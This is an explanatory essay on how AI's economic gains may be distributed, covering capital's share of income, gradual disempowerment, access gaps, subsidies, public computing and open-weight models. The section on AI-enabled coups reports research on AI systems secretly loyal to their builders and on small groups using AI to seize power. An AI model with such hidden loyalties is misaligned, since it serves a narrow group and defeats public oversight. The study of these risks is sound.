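Suppose a law office charges $100 for a contract review, the full $100 pays for the lawyer's time, and software can do the same review with $20 worth of chips and electricity. Law offices compete for clients, so they pass any savings on to clients. Who gets the other $80 depends on whether the developer has close rivals and whether chips are scarce.

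| | Developer's profit | Owners of chips and power | Client's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer without close rivals | $70 | $20 | $10 |
| Rival developers, plentiful chips | $0 | $20 | $80 |
| Rival developers, scarce chips | $0 | $50 | $50 |

In all three cases the lawyer loses $100 of work, but the gains go to different people. The developer's profit goes to founders, staff and investors, many of whom bought in before the public could. The payment for chips and power goes to anyone with shares or a pension fund, in proportion to what they hold. The saving goes to every client who can afford a contract review, including people who own nothing.

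The market in 2026 looks most like the bottom row, since token prices fell while chip rents rose. Earlier technologies also made most of their money for people who didn't own them. Trammell and Patel (2025) note in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that most of the growth from railways went to people who bought and sold the goods carried by rail, rather than to railway owners.

A country that imports AI can do worse, because the $70 leaves the country if a foreign monopoly takes it. In a model by Athey and Morton, workers in such countries lose jobs and purchasing power at the same time, according to Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI*.

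### If machines could do all the work

Competition between AI developers can eliminate their profits, but chip owners can still earn income. Economist Trammell and podcaster Patel argue that this ownership would eventually determine almost everyone's income.

Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth keeps concentrating unless governments redistribute it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think this was wrong about the past because workers can only use so much capital. A worker with two hands, for example, gets little use from a third hammer. As the rich accumulated more capital, the return on it fell and the wages of people who could use it rose, so the concentration of wealth corrected itself.

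Full automation would end that correction. Full automation here means that machines are plentiful and can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it. An extra machine would no longer need a worker, so the return on machines would not fall as they multiplied. Capital's share of income would then climb towards 100 percent. People might still work, and their wages might even be high, but wages would be small compared with income from capital.

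Income would then be about as unequal as ownership, which is far more unequal than pay. In 2023 the richest 1 percent of American households owned 54 percent of the shares that households held in public companies. The next 9 percent owned 39 percent, and the poorer half owned 1 percent. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything, is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and probably well over 0.9 for shares. The highest Gini on record for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. About half of what poorer Americans own is housing, which contributes nothing to making robots or chips.

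Suppose two households each earn $60,000 in wages, but one owns $20,000 of shares and the other owns $1 million. At a return of 5 percent, their total incomes are $61,000 and $110,000. If machines become able to do everything, and the return rises to 20 percent and stays there while wages do not change, their incomes in the first year are $64,000 and $260,000. Their incomes in later years depend on how much of the return each household reinvests.

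| Wealth after 30 years | First household | Second household | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reinvest half | $349,000 | $17 million | 50 |
| First reinvests a quarter, second three quarters | $86,000 | $66 million | 770 |
| The same, and the second earns 24 percent | $86,000 | $143 million | 1,660 |

Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses a case in which equally good AI advisers earn everyone the same return, so today's relative wealth gaps persist. If a poorer and a richer household both reinvest half of that return, the poorer one can become 17 times richer without getting any closer to the richer one. Trammell and Patel expect the gaps to widen instead, because rich people have tended to save more and large investors can buy into private companies that small savers cannot. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent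 in 2000 to 19 percent in recent data.

The table leaves out taxes and saving from wages. Such saving would help the first household for some years, but a wage that stays at $60,000 matters less and less beside a fortune that doubles every few years. Starting a business would not help once machines are better entrepreneurs than people. Poor countries would face the same problem. They have grown quickly by importing equipment that made their workers more productive, and this would no longer give them an advantage. Oil and minerals would help only a little, because natural resources earn about 5 percent of world income.

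### How economists reply

Much of the argument depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If σ is this elasticity, the number of workers is fixed and technology does not otherwise change, then

capital's income ÷ labour's income is proportional to (capital per worker)^(1 − 1/σ).

If capital earns 40 percent of income and capital per worker rises tenfold, capital's share falls to about 6 percent when the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5, but rises to about 68 percent when it is 2. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Their critics agree about the past but disagree with them about how far AI will raise the elasticity.

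*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), an article in the economics newsletter Economic Forces, accepts that AI could push the elasticity above one and raise capital's share. But it argues that the share would reach 100 percent only if people became worthless at every task or capital kept accumulating forever. Owners keep buying machines only while the return covers the value the machines lose each year plus a reward for waiting. AI hardware might lose 30 percent of its value a year because better hardware replaces it. If savers also want 3 percent, a $100 machine has to earn $33 a year, however many machines already exist. If the return falls below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 60 or 70 percent.

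This hurdle is high but not obviously out of reach. At Jones and Tonetti's ratio of $2.50 of capital to each dollar of yearly output, machines that did all the work would return 40 percent of their value a year, before subtracting wear and obsolescence. Scarce land or energy could still push the return below the hurdle later.

Income could become extremely unequal even without full automation. If capital's share of national income stopped rising at 70 percent, and capital income were as unequal as stock ownership, the richest tenth would receive about 65 percent of national income from capital alone. That is an upper estimate, because wealth as a whole is less concentrated than stocks.

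Workers gain more when a higher return leads people to build many more machines, as in Korinek and colleagues' model. The same response makes this capital hard to tax, because owners can react to a tax by building fewer machines, which lowers wages.

Workers could also keep a large share of income if people want some things done by a person. Trammell examines this possibility in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), using this measure of satisfaction:

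*u* = 10 × (1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*)).

Here *K* is the amount of machine-made goods and *L* the amount of human service. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction, and human service at most one. If *L* stays at 1 and prices reflect what people would give for a little more of each, people spend 9 percent of their money on human service when *K* is 1, 52 percent when *K* is 5, and 99 percent when *K* is 10. By then they have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them.

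Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, told Patel that this could apply to ordinary jobs. A clinic might automate everything except the moment when a doctor explains a diagnosis, because patients will pay more to hear it from a person. Imas also described an experiment in which people offered real money for an art print. They offered much more for a unique print if a person had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human-made print but the same amount for the AI-made one. So people may pay for a connection with a particular person, which is hard to sell on a large scale.

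Trammell still expects labour's share to shrink towards zero in the long run. New things to buy have kept singers' share of spending tiny, although people in medieval Mongolia could have reasoned that once they had enough horses, yurts and yogurt, they would spend the rest on singers. Machine-made goods may also stay valuable where people compete, as in lawsuits and wars. And human services take up time that people might prefer to spend on something else. Imas's main point is that nobody has measured how much extra people would pay to have a human do each stage of a job. Until someone does, economists can't rule out either a high or a very low labour share in a highly automated economy.

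Trammell and Patel's argument also assumes that the rich can keep what they own. *Dos Capital*, a reply by Mowshowitz, lists among their assumptions a stable world that continues to support humans. Shares have value only as long as courts and governments honour them, so even the owners' position depends on who holds political power.

### Why governments need their citizens

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people produce taxes and profits, and because they can threaten leaders' hold on power by voting or rebelling. A state funded by income tax benefits from good schools, because educated workers pay more tax. If AI companies paid most of the tax, a government seeking only revenue would build power stations instead of schools.

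*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. People influence institutions openly, through votes, strikes and purchases, but also because institutions need their work. Police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and officials can apply a harsh rule leniently. If AI did these jobs, citizens would keep the vote but lose the influence that came from doing the work.

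AI could disempower people in relative or absolute terms. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably, perhaps better than now, while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Either could happen without a sudden takeover, as each firm or ministry replaces people with AI to avoid falling behind. Firms that grow rich this way can then lobby for rules that let them continue.

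Both works compare this future with states that depend on oil revenue. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine quote this comparison from the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who argue that rulers share oil money when they fear revolt.

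Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Norway was already a stable democracy with capable officials when it found oil. Another study that Drago and Laine cite found that strongly democratic countries generally escaped the political damage, which is encouraging for countries that are democratic before AI replaces much of their workforce. But even oil states need human soldiers and officials, so they don't show how a government would behave if it needed almost nobody.

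Some warning signs would appear in tax records. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine suggest watching for rich countries' budgets to start looking like those of oil states.

### How much of this needs full automation

Individual workers can lose bargaining power long before then. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, points out that economic power shifts as soon as an employer can compare a worker's output with the price of an automated alternative. For example, a lawyer may accept lower pay because the employer could buy software to do the same work.

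Workers as a group could keep their power for much longer. If AI did 90 percent of the work but electricians still had to maintain the power supply, a strike by electricians could stop nearly everything. People who do essential tasks that AI cannot do would have more influence over the state, although there would be fewer of these people. Governments would stop needing workers only when machines could do virtually all essential work, including repairs and policing.

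People can vote however productive they are. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court them. Trammell and Patel think redistribution could become easier, because governments would no longer need to let people keep a large share of their earnings to encourage hard work. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, notes that humans would still elect representatives and regulate AI. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections could continue while officials relied on AI to draft, explain and carry out laws. Electing a new government might then change little of what the state did.

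Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. Each change reinforces the next, whereas in history people have often organised against changes they disliked. The votes against data centres in November 2026 are a small example. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not coordinate to stop the process. They answer that companies would use their wealth to shape opinion and policy, which is possible but has not been demonstrated.

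The speed of job losses may affect how strong the opposition is. Imas argues that a quick rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points would become a national emergency and prompt a response. Gradual losses might not prompt one. American telephone companies took about 20 years to automate their operators' work, and many operators ended up in worse-paid jobs, but there was no comparable crisis.

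### How a small group could seize power

A coup normally needs many people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn that AI more capable than people could let a small group, in a government or an AI company, seize power without that cooperation. Leaders might keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion, weapons development and hacking until they were strong enough to take over. An AI system might also be secretly loyal to the people who built it.

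A group could use AI to stage a coup before machines do all the work in the economy, once AI is good enough at planning and hacking and armed forces rely on it. AI developers already have models that only their own staff can use, but that is a long way from being able to overthrow a state. Nobody has carried out such a coup, so the concern rests on reasoning about what AI might do. A group that seized power while people still ran the farms and power stations would need those people to keep working. If machines did that work, citizens would have much less chance of reversing the coup.

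Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers audit their systems for hidden loyalties, enforce rules against misuse and share their most capable systems with several outside groups. Governments should buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one company's hidden instructions can't control them all. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on rebalancing power, proposes that the state's emergency uses of AI end automatically on a set date and that independent boards be able to withdraw permission. These measures have to be in place before any group controls the army, because such a group could ignore them.

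Rival developers offer protection because a small group gains less from secret access if others have comparable models. Rival countries offer less protection, since they might stop a new regime from dominating its neighbours but would do little for its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues also expect international rivalry to push governments to hand military and administrative decisions to AI sooner.

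### Wide access and public control

Giving everyone access to advanced AI would help small firms compete and help journalists, opposition parties and courts check what powerful institutions were doing. But using AI does not give people a share in its ownership or a vote. If machines did all the work, access alone would not provide people with an income or give the state a reason to listen to them.

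Drago and Laine want developers to favour AI that makes people more productive, and later AI that answers to individual users, along with stronger democratic institutions. Trammell and Patel doubt that steering technology can keep labour essential forever, because the reward for replacing workers grows as wages rise. They suggest that people who are no longer needed for production might still have power if they could cause enough damage. That would be a dangerous basis for democracy, since the ability to cause mass harm is what makes some models too risky to release. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe. It adds that concentration alone does not prove permanent disempowerment, which would also require elections, courts and other means of correction to fail.

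Public ownership would give the income from AI to the state instead of private shareholders, but it could concentrate power. Trammell and Patel note that a state could own all capital and still let AI-run businesses compete, with citizens receiving cash. But in the volume that Agrawal and colleagues introduce, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI could make central decision-making more efficient than markets for the first time. The government would then have less practical reason to leave decisions to anyone else. Drago and Laine warn that if a single body controls AI and it or a later leader becomes corrupt, nobody outside it will be strong enough to correct it.

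How citizens receive their share also matters. Imas worries about people who depend on a government payment, because whoever wins the next election can cut it. Shares in citizens' own names would give them property that a court could defend. A government could still change the law to take the shares, but it would have to do so openly, whereas it could let a payment lose value by not raising it with prices.

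## Who can use AI, and how governments try to widen access

In the first three months of 2026, 17.8 percent of the world's working-age people used a generative AI product, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The share was 27.5 percent in the Global North, broadly the richer countries, and 15.4 percent in the Global South. The United Arab Emirates led with 70.1 percent. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, came 21st with 31.3 percent.

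Microsoft estimates that the gap in AI use between the Global North and the Global South widened from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.1 in early 2026. In relative terms the gap barely changed. People in the South were 57 percent as likely as people in the North to use AI at the start of that period and 56 percent as likely at the end. AI use in poorer countries is growing at nearly the same rate from a lower base, so they are neither catching up nor falling far behind. Microsoft bases these estimates on data from its own products and adjusts for the devices people use, so they are probably least reliable where most people go online by phone.

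A large part of the gap comes from internet access, which 90.1 percent of people in the North have, compared with 65.7 percent in the South. Among people online, roughly 31 percent use AI in the North and 23 percent in the South. If everyone got a connection and newcomers used AI as much as people already online, the gap would shrink by about two fifths. Language matters too. The share of South Koreans using AI rose 43 percent in less than a year, and Microsoft thinks AI's better performance in Asian languages helped drive growth across the region.

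National income only partly explains how much a country uses AI. Anthropic (2026) found that countries with 1 percent higher GDP per person use Claude about 0.7 percent more per person. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, used the same data to show that this pattern does not hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. AI use can also vary widely within a country. Ten cities with less than a tenth of India's people have about half of its AI users, according to OpenAI figures in *OpenAI ranks India among top AI markets globally, highlights adoption gap*.

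### Income and education in the United States

USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* gives household figures for June 2025, and NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) tracks personal use over the same year.

| Americans who used AI | Lower group | Higher group |
|---|---|---|
| By household income, June 2025 | 40.2% (under $25,000) | 76.7% ($150,000 or more) |
| By education, in the household, June 2025 | 29.6% (did not finish high school) | 74.9% (bachelor's degree) |
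| By education, personal use, April 2025 | 39% (high school or less) | 59% (bachelor's degree or more) |
| By education, personal use, November 2025 | 50% (high school or less) | 78% (bachelor's degree or more) |

The differences are wider at work. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in an October 2025 Federal Reserve survey, workers with graduate degrees were more than four times as likely to use generative AI on the job as those with only a high school diploma. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, found that 42.7 percent of full-time workers used AI at work, compared with 24.7 percent of part-time workers. Many office workers have employers who pay for AI and show them how to use it, while cleaners and part-time shop assistants usually have to find a use for it on their own.

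Price probably isn't the main reason most non-users avoid AI. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that about half of American adults did not use chatbots in February 2026. Six in ten non-users said lack of interest was a major reason, while fewer than a third said not knowing how to use them was. Only 5 percent thought they were highly likely to start within a year. The survey did not list cost as a possible reason, but several leading chatbots have free versions. A government that paid for everyone's subscription would therefore spend much of the money on people who already use AI.

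### A free chatbot and a working agent

People who use AI vary enormously in how much they use it. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) describes a hierarchy that runs from free users through paying and "power" users to people who test models before the public can buy them. About one in 18 of ChatGPT's weekly users paid in early 2026, rising to about one in 12 by December.

A $20 subscription covers far less than heavy use. The software company that He and colleagues followed was spending $856 per developer per month on a single AI tool, or more than $10,000 a year. That is about two fifths of the income of a household earning $25,000 a year.

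Money is only part of the explanation, though. Among people on the same paid ChatGPT plan, a heavy user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as much of the model's reasoning as the median user, according to OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026). Usage also varies widely among firms that can all buy the same models. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* compares the tenth of business customers that use AI most with the middle tenth. The leading firms generated 2.6 times as many output tokens per user in January 2026 and 8.3 times as many in June. They had handed whole jobs to agents, while typical firms were still mostly asking questions.

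Tokens are a crude measure of benefit, since a short answer can be worth more than a long one. Still, better-paid work tends to use more of them. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that a typical conversation about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as one about tasks from the worst-paid third.

Some of the heaviest individual users live in poorer countries. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam lead OpenAI's ranking of reasoning use per paying subscriber. But $20 a month is a lot of money in those countries, so the people who pay it are probably unusually committed, as OpenAI acknowledges. The ranking is good evidence that people in poorer countries can make full use of advanced AI, but it doesn't show that most of them have access to it.

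### Whether falling prices close the gap

Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US communications regulator, calls unequal access to machine intelligence a "token divide" and warns in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* that falling prices alone will not close it. Frazier (2026), who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, goes further in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, fearing a "tokenocracy" in which justice, opportunity and self-government go to whoever has the largest AI budget.

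The American figures support Wheeler. Between April and November 2025, the price of a given quality of AI was falling several-fold a year, yet the gap in personal use between people with a degree and people with a high school education or less grew from 20 to 28 points. Basic chatbots were free throughout, so lower prices could change little. However, Anthropic found that use of Claude was becoming more even across American states and would equalise in two to five years if the trend lasted, though large differences would remain between people in the same state.

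Frazier worries mainly about contests. Landlords hire lawyers and tenants usually don't, and AI could widen that advantage. If a landlord spends $500 on AI and a tenant spends $5, a tenfold fall in price gives each ten times as much AI, but the landlord still has a hundred times as much as the tenant. Whether this matters depends on the case. A tenant whose eviction notice arrived too late needs to find one fact and one rule, and more computing won't help the landlord change either. In a long commercial dispute, each additional search of the documents might turn up something useful, so the side with the bigger budget keeps gaining.

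Frazier also cites a Stanford study in which law professors preferred AI's answers to complex legal questions over other professors' answers 75 percent of the time. If answers that good cost a few cents, many tenants could soon afford the legal analysis they need. They would still have to know to ask, give the model the right facts and turn up in court.

Both Axios and Frazier compare AI with electricity. By 1930 nearly 90 percent of American urban homes had electricity, but only about 10 percent of farms did, because private utilities saw no profit in running wires to scattered customers. Connecting the farms took years of federal loans. The comparison fits internet access better than AI itself. Internet access is also expensive to bring to a remote farm, but once the farm is online, answering a farmer's questions costs no more than answering a city resident's.

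### The "Right to AI"

OpenAI's head of policy proposed a "Right to AI" in August 2025 in Semafor's *To get AI right, it should be a right*, arguing that industrialisation had led to public education, minimum wages and social security, and that AI calls for its own set of rights. OpenAI returned to the idea in April 2026 in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*. The company believes people need useful, affordable AI to take part in the economy, but that not everyone needs the most powerful models.

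That is a sensible standard for translation, bookkeeping and other everyday work that last year's model can do. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends something similar for developing countries, arguing that they can gain most from cheap "small AI" that does specific tasks in local languages. Poor countries could afford this now, but not frontier access for everyone.

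The objection is that a guaranteed minimum can become a permanent second tier. Caribou's *Is compute the new airtime?* suggests that the next digital divide may be between different experiences of AI, depending on who has to economise and whose use someone else subsidises. A weaker model puts people at a disadvantage against those with better ones. It also makes more mistakes, and the people who depend on it are often those least able to spot them. A tenant, for example, may miss a legal deadline because the model invented a false one that a lawyer would have noticed.

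For these reasons, a minimum that specifies how well AI must perform a task would protect people better than one that specifies which model they get. A government could require, for example, that an AI service for benefit claimants answer questions about benefits as accurately as a trained adviser. Officials could test this each year and pay for a stronger model wherever a cheap one failed. OpenAI's "useful" could mean this kind of minimum, or it could mean whatever the company's free plan offers.

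A right also needs someone with a duty to provide it, and OpenAI would be an obvious supplier here. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, treats the April paper as marketing by a company facing tougher competition and preparing to sell shares. Nemitz (2026), in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'*, is also suspicious of the paper's promises. Heise's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* makes the same complaint about the company's usage figures, since OpenAI would benefit most if people used AI more. These concerns are a good reason for governments to write the terms of wider access themselves, though they don't make it a bad policy.

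### Free subscriptions and national deals

The quickest way to widen access is to give people an existing product. Companies do this to win customers. In November 2025, OpenAI began giving Indian users a free year of ChatGPT Go, a basic plan that normally costs 399 rupees (about $4.50) a month. Governments can also buy access in bulk. Estonia has put ChatGPT Edu, a version for schools and universities, into every secondary school, and OpenAI reports that more than 60 percent of teachers use it weekly. Greece is piloting AI lessons and training teachers.

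Covering a whole country would cost far more. In August 2025, the Guardian reported that Altman and Britain's technology secretary had discussed giving every resident ChatGPT Plus, at a cost of up to £2 billion. That is about £29 per person, or slightly less than two months' subscription at the normal price of $20 a month. The talks did not lead to a deal. A supplier might accept such a low price if it expected to charge more once schools and offices depended on the service.

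A subsidy can entrench a supplier. Pupils learn one company's product and teachers build lessons around it, so the government finds it hard to switch when the contract ends. Rivals then lose customers they might have won on price or quality. A government can reduce this risk by signing short contracts, paying for at least two suppliers and requiring that users can move their records to another supplier. Each of these measures makes a discount harder to negotiate, because the company wants the deal partly to gain loyal users.

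### An allowance of tokens

Frazier proposes a federal "token floor", a monthly allowance that each American could spend with any certified AI company. The Treasury would negotiate bulk prices with these companies. Frazier's example is Maria, who owns a taqueria in Laredo and has only a free chatbot that stops after five exchanges. Her landlord, insurer and largest competitor all use AI against her interests. With the allowance, she could pay for legal help one month and business planning the next.

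Frazier does not say how large the allowance would be. At OpenRouter's average prices in November 2026, $5 would pay for about 3,500 ordinary chatbot requests, far more than most people make in a month. Alternatively, it would pay for about 500 requests from an agent, or a little over an hour of continuous work. With a frontier model that costs $3 per million tokens, the same $5 would last an agent less than three minutes, before any discount for text the provider has stored. A modest allowance could therefore guarantee everyone a good chatbot, but it would not let Maria run agents the way her larger competitor does.

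Giving $5 a month to some 270 million American adults would cost about $16 billion a year. Frazier suggests paying for it with a levy on the revenue of large frontier developers, or with money from the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone and internet connections. The fund spends only about $8 billion a year, and taking money from broadband would be self-defeating for people who still lack it. The levy is more promising, although developers would get much of the money back when people spent their tokens. They would also try to pass the cost on to paying customers.

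Frazier prefers this to Altman's idea of "universal basic compute", a share of a future OpenAI model for every citizen, because Altman's plan would make everyone dependent on one private company. Letting people choose among certified suppliers is an improvement, but the certification rules would still need watching because large companies can afford long audits that a new competitor can't.

Subsidies for tokens also work less well when chips are scarce. If every chip is already in use, a subsidy can't increase total AI use in the short run. It raises prices instead, and part of the money goes to chip owners. Chip rents rose through the second half of 2026, so a large scheme would have had this effect. It would make sense to start small and expand as data centres open.

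### Public computing centres

People who want to build or study AI need access to chips as well as finished models. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* that whoever controls the infrastructure will determine whether large companies or new entrepreneurs build future applications. A public computing centre gives a start-up or a university an alternative to a cloud company that may also be its competitor.

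The United States began piloting its National AI Research Resource in January 2024. Researchers whose proposals are accepted get free computing time, data and models, some donated by companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. The task force that designed the full version estimated in 2023 that it would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. That is less than 1 percent of what OpenAI has committed to spending on computing in 2026. The full version could pay for academics to test developers' claims and study questions that no company has a reason to fund, but it could not produce a frontier model.

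India subsidises the rental of AI chips owned by private companies. The government pays up to 40 percent of the cost for approved start-ups, researchers and public bodies. By October 2025 the scheme offered about 38,000 chips at an average of 65 rupees (roughly 75 US cents) an hour, according to India's Press Information Bureau. At that rate, a start-up could rent 1,000 chips for a month for about $540,000. The scheme is part of a national AI programme with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.2 billion) over five years. It is cheap for the government, which doesn't have to build anything, but approved users still need enough money to pay the rest of the bill.

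Europe is planning on a larger scale. In November 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories" for about €30 billion (Xinhua, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*, 2026). Public and private investors would jointly fund these large computing centres. The Commission's original 2025 plan was for around 100,000 advanced chips at each site, or about 700,000 across all seven. Each of the newest chips has the computing power of at least two Nvidia H100s, so the seven sites together might match what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. OpenAI will probably have several times as much by the time they open.

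That comparison matters much more if Europe wants to build frontier models than if it wants to give hospitals, universities and small firms reliable computing. Either way, much of the money is likely to go to Nvidia, since few other companies sell chips that researchers can use with their existing software. Europe would depend less on American cloud companies, but its dependence on Nvidia would not fall.

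### Models built with public money

A government can also fund the development of a model. In September 2025, two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens from more than a thousand languages, including Romansh, which few companies would find profitable to serve. They also published the weights and a full account of the training data, so outsiders can check what went into it.

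The final training run of a model like this is surprisingly affordable. A common rule of thumb is six calculations per parameter per token:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations.

Training Apertus would take about 4.4 million hours on a chip that does 400 trillion useful calculations a second. At $2.50 an hour, that would cost roughly $11 million, not counting salaries, data or failed experiments. OpenAI spent roughly 700 times as much on research computing in 2025, which helps explain why Apertus was well behind the best models when it came out.

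Running a public model can cost more than training it. If 10 million people each sent it ten requests a day, at the average price of a person's request on OpenRouter, running it would cost about $52 million a year, nearly five times the cost of the training run. The government would also need a new model every year or two to keep people from returning to commercial chatbots. Public models therefore make the most sense for needs that companies don't meet, such as those of people who speak small languages, or of courts and archives that need to know exactly how a model works.

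### What happened when students got AI tutors

All these schemes assume that people who get AI will benefit from it. Three randomised trials from 2026 tested this in education, with sharply different results.

In Sierra Leone, teachers used Google's Gemini tutor with their classes for eight weeks. Google DeepMind reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) that mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. A gain of that size moves an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Stronger students gained the most, so the lessons probably widened the gap within each class. Google tested its own product, and eight weeks is too short to know whether the gains last.

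In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the teaching website Khan Academy. Students who also had the site's AI tutor made small gains, similar to those of students who used the site without it. They seldom opened the tutor, though it was always available. A child who is stuck on a problem may not want to type out a question about it.

Access to an AI tutor lowered students' grades at a US university. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, followed 30 instructors and found that final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the tutor than in other sections of the same course. A drop of that size would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. One possible reason is that students let the tutor do work they would have learned from doing themselves.

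These trials used different products with students of different ages, so they cannot prove that teachers made the difference. But the largest gains came where a teacher decided when the class would use AI and for what. A ministry that buys only subscriptions may get results closer to Tennessee's. Paying for teachers' training and time would raise the cost per pupil, and extra help for weaker students would raise it further. Without that extra help, though, children who are already ahead might get most of the benefit.

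## Open-weight models and competition law as ways to spread AI

Subsidised subscriptions and tokens give people access to models that a few companies still control. Governments can also try to weaken that control by encouraging developers to publish their models' weights, so that anyone with suitable chips can run them, or by using competition law to stop powerful companies from buying or shutting out rivals.

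### What a download provides

A law office that downloads an open-weight model can run it on its own computers, without sending clients' contracts to an outside company. It can train the model further on its old contracts and, if the licence allows, sell the improved version to other offices. The developer cannot change the downloaded copy, raise its price or take it back.

An office that runs an open model itself still has to pay for chips. Suppose a server with eight AI chips costs $32 an hour to rent and can process 160 million tokens in that time. An office that uses the server 5 percent of the time pays $4 per million tokens. A hosting company that shares it among thousands of customers and keeps it 80 percent busy pays 25 cents. Most small organisations are therefore better off paying a host to run an open model for them, unless they need to keep their data in-house.

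Users can also choose a smaller model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on a general index in September. The best model that fits on one server trailed by ten points, and the best that fits on one chip by 23. In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, the most common complaint about open models was the cost of computing, which 27 percent named. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for open software, so its evidence of open models' drawbacks is more persuasive than its enthusiasm for them.

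Open-weight models rarely come with their training data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of the data that the usual definition of open source requires. Without that account, outsiders cannot rebuild the model. Downloading a model also does not entitle users to the next one. If the developer stops publishing, they keep a model that falls further behind newer ones every month.

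### How rival hosts push prices down

If one host charges 90 cents per million tokens for an open model, another can offer the same model for 60 cents. In the example above, hosts can keep undercutting each other until the price is a little over 25 cents. A closed model might cost the same to run, but its developer can charge $3 because nobody else has the weights.

Hosting has become a large business. The host Fireworks was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). That was twice what OpenAI's service for software developers was handling at the end of March.

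Competition between hosts also limits what the original developer can charge. In August, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, raised its prices for output tokens to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla describes as the first increase in an open model's list price. Customers could switch to another host that runs the same weights. Switching helps only if that host can run the model about as cheaply as DeepSeek does, and it doesn't protect customers from higher chip rents, which every host has to pay.

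### How far behind open models are

AI researcher Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures how far an open model trails closed ones by counting back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) use much the same method with tests of hacking ability.

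| What the estimate covers | How far behind | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro, Chinese), 3 December | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, best American open model (Amazon Ergo), 3 December | 177 days | Raschka |
| Length of task an agent can complete, September | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Hacking ability, October | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Hacking ability, July | 4 to 7 months | AISI |

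The lag grows daily until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer, Moonshot AI, released the weights on 4 November. Among earlier flagship models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, so there is no clear trend. AISI found that the gap in hacking, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had since narrowed.

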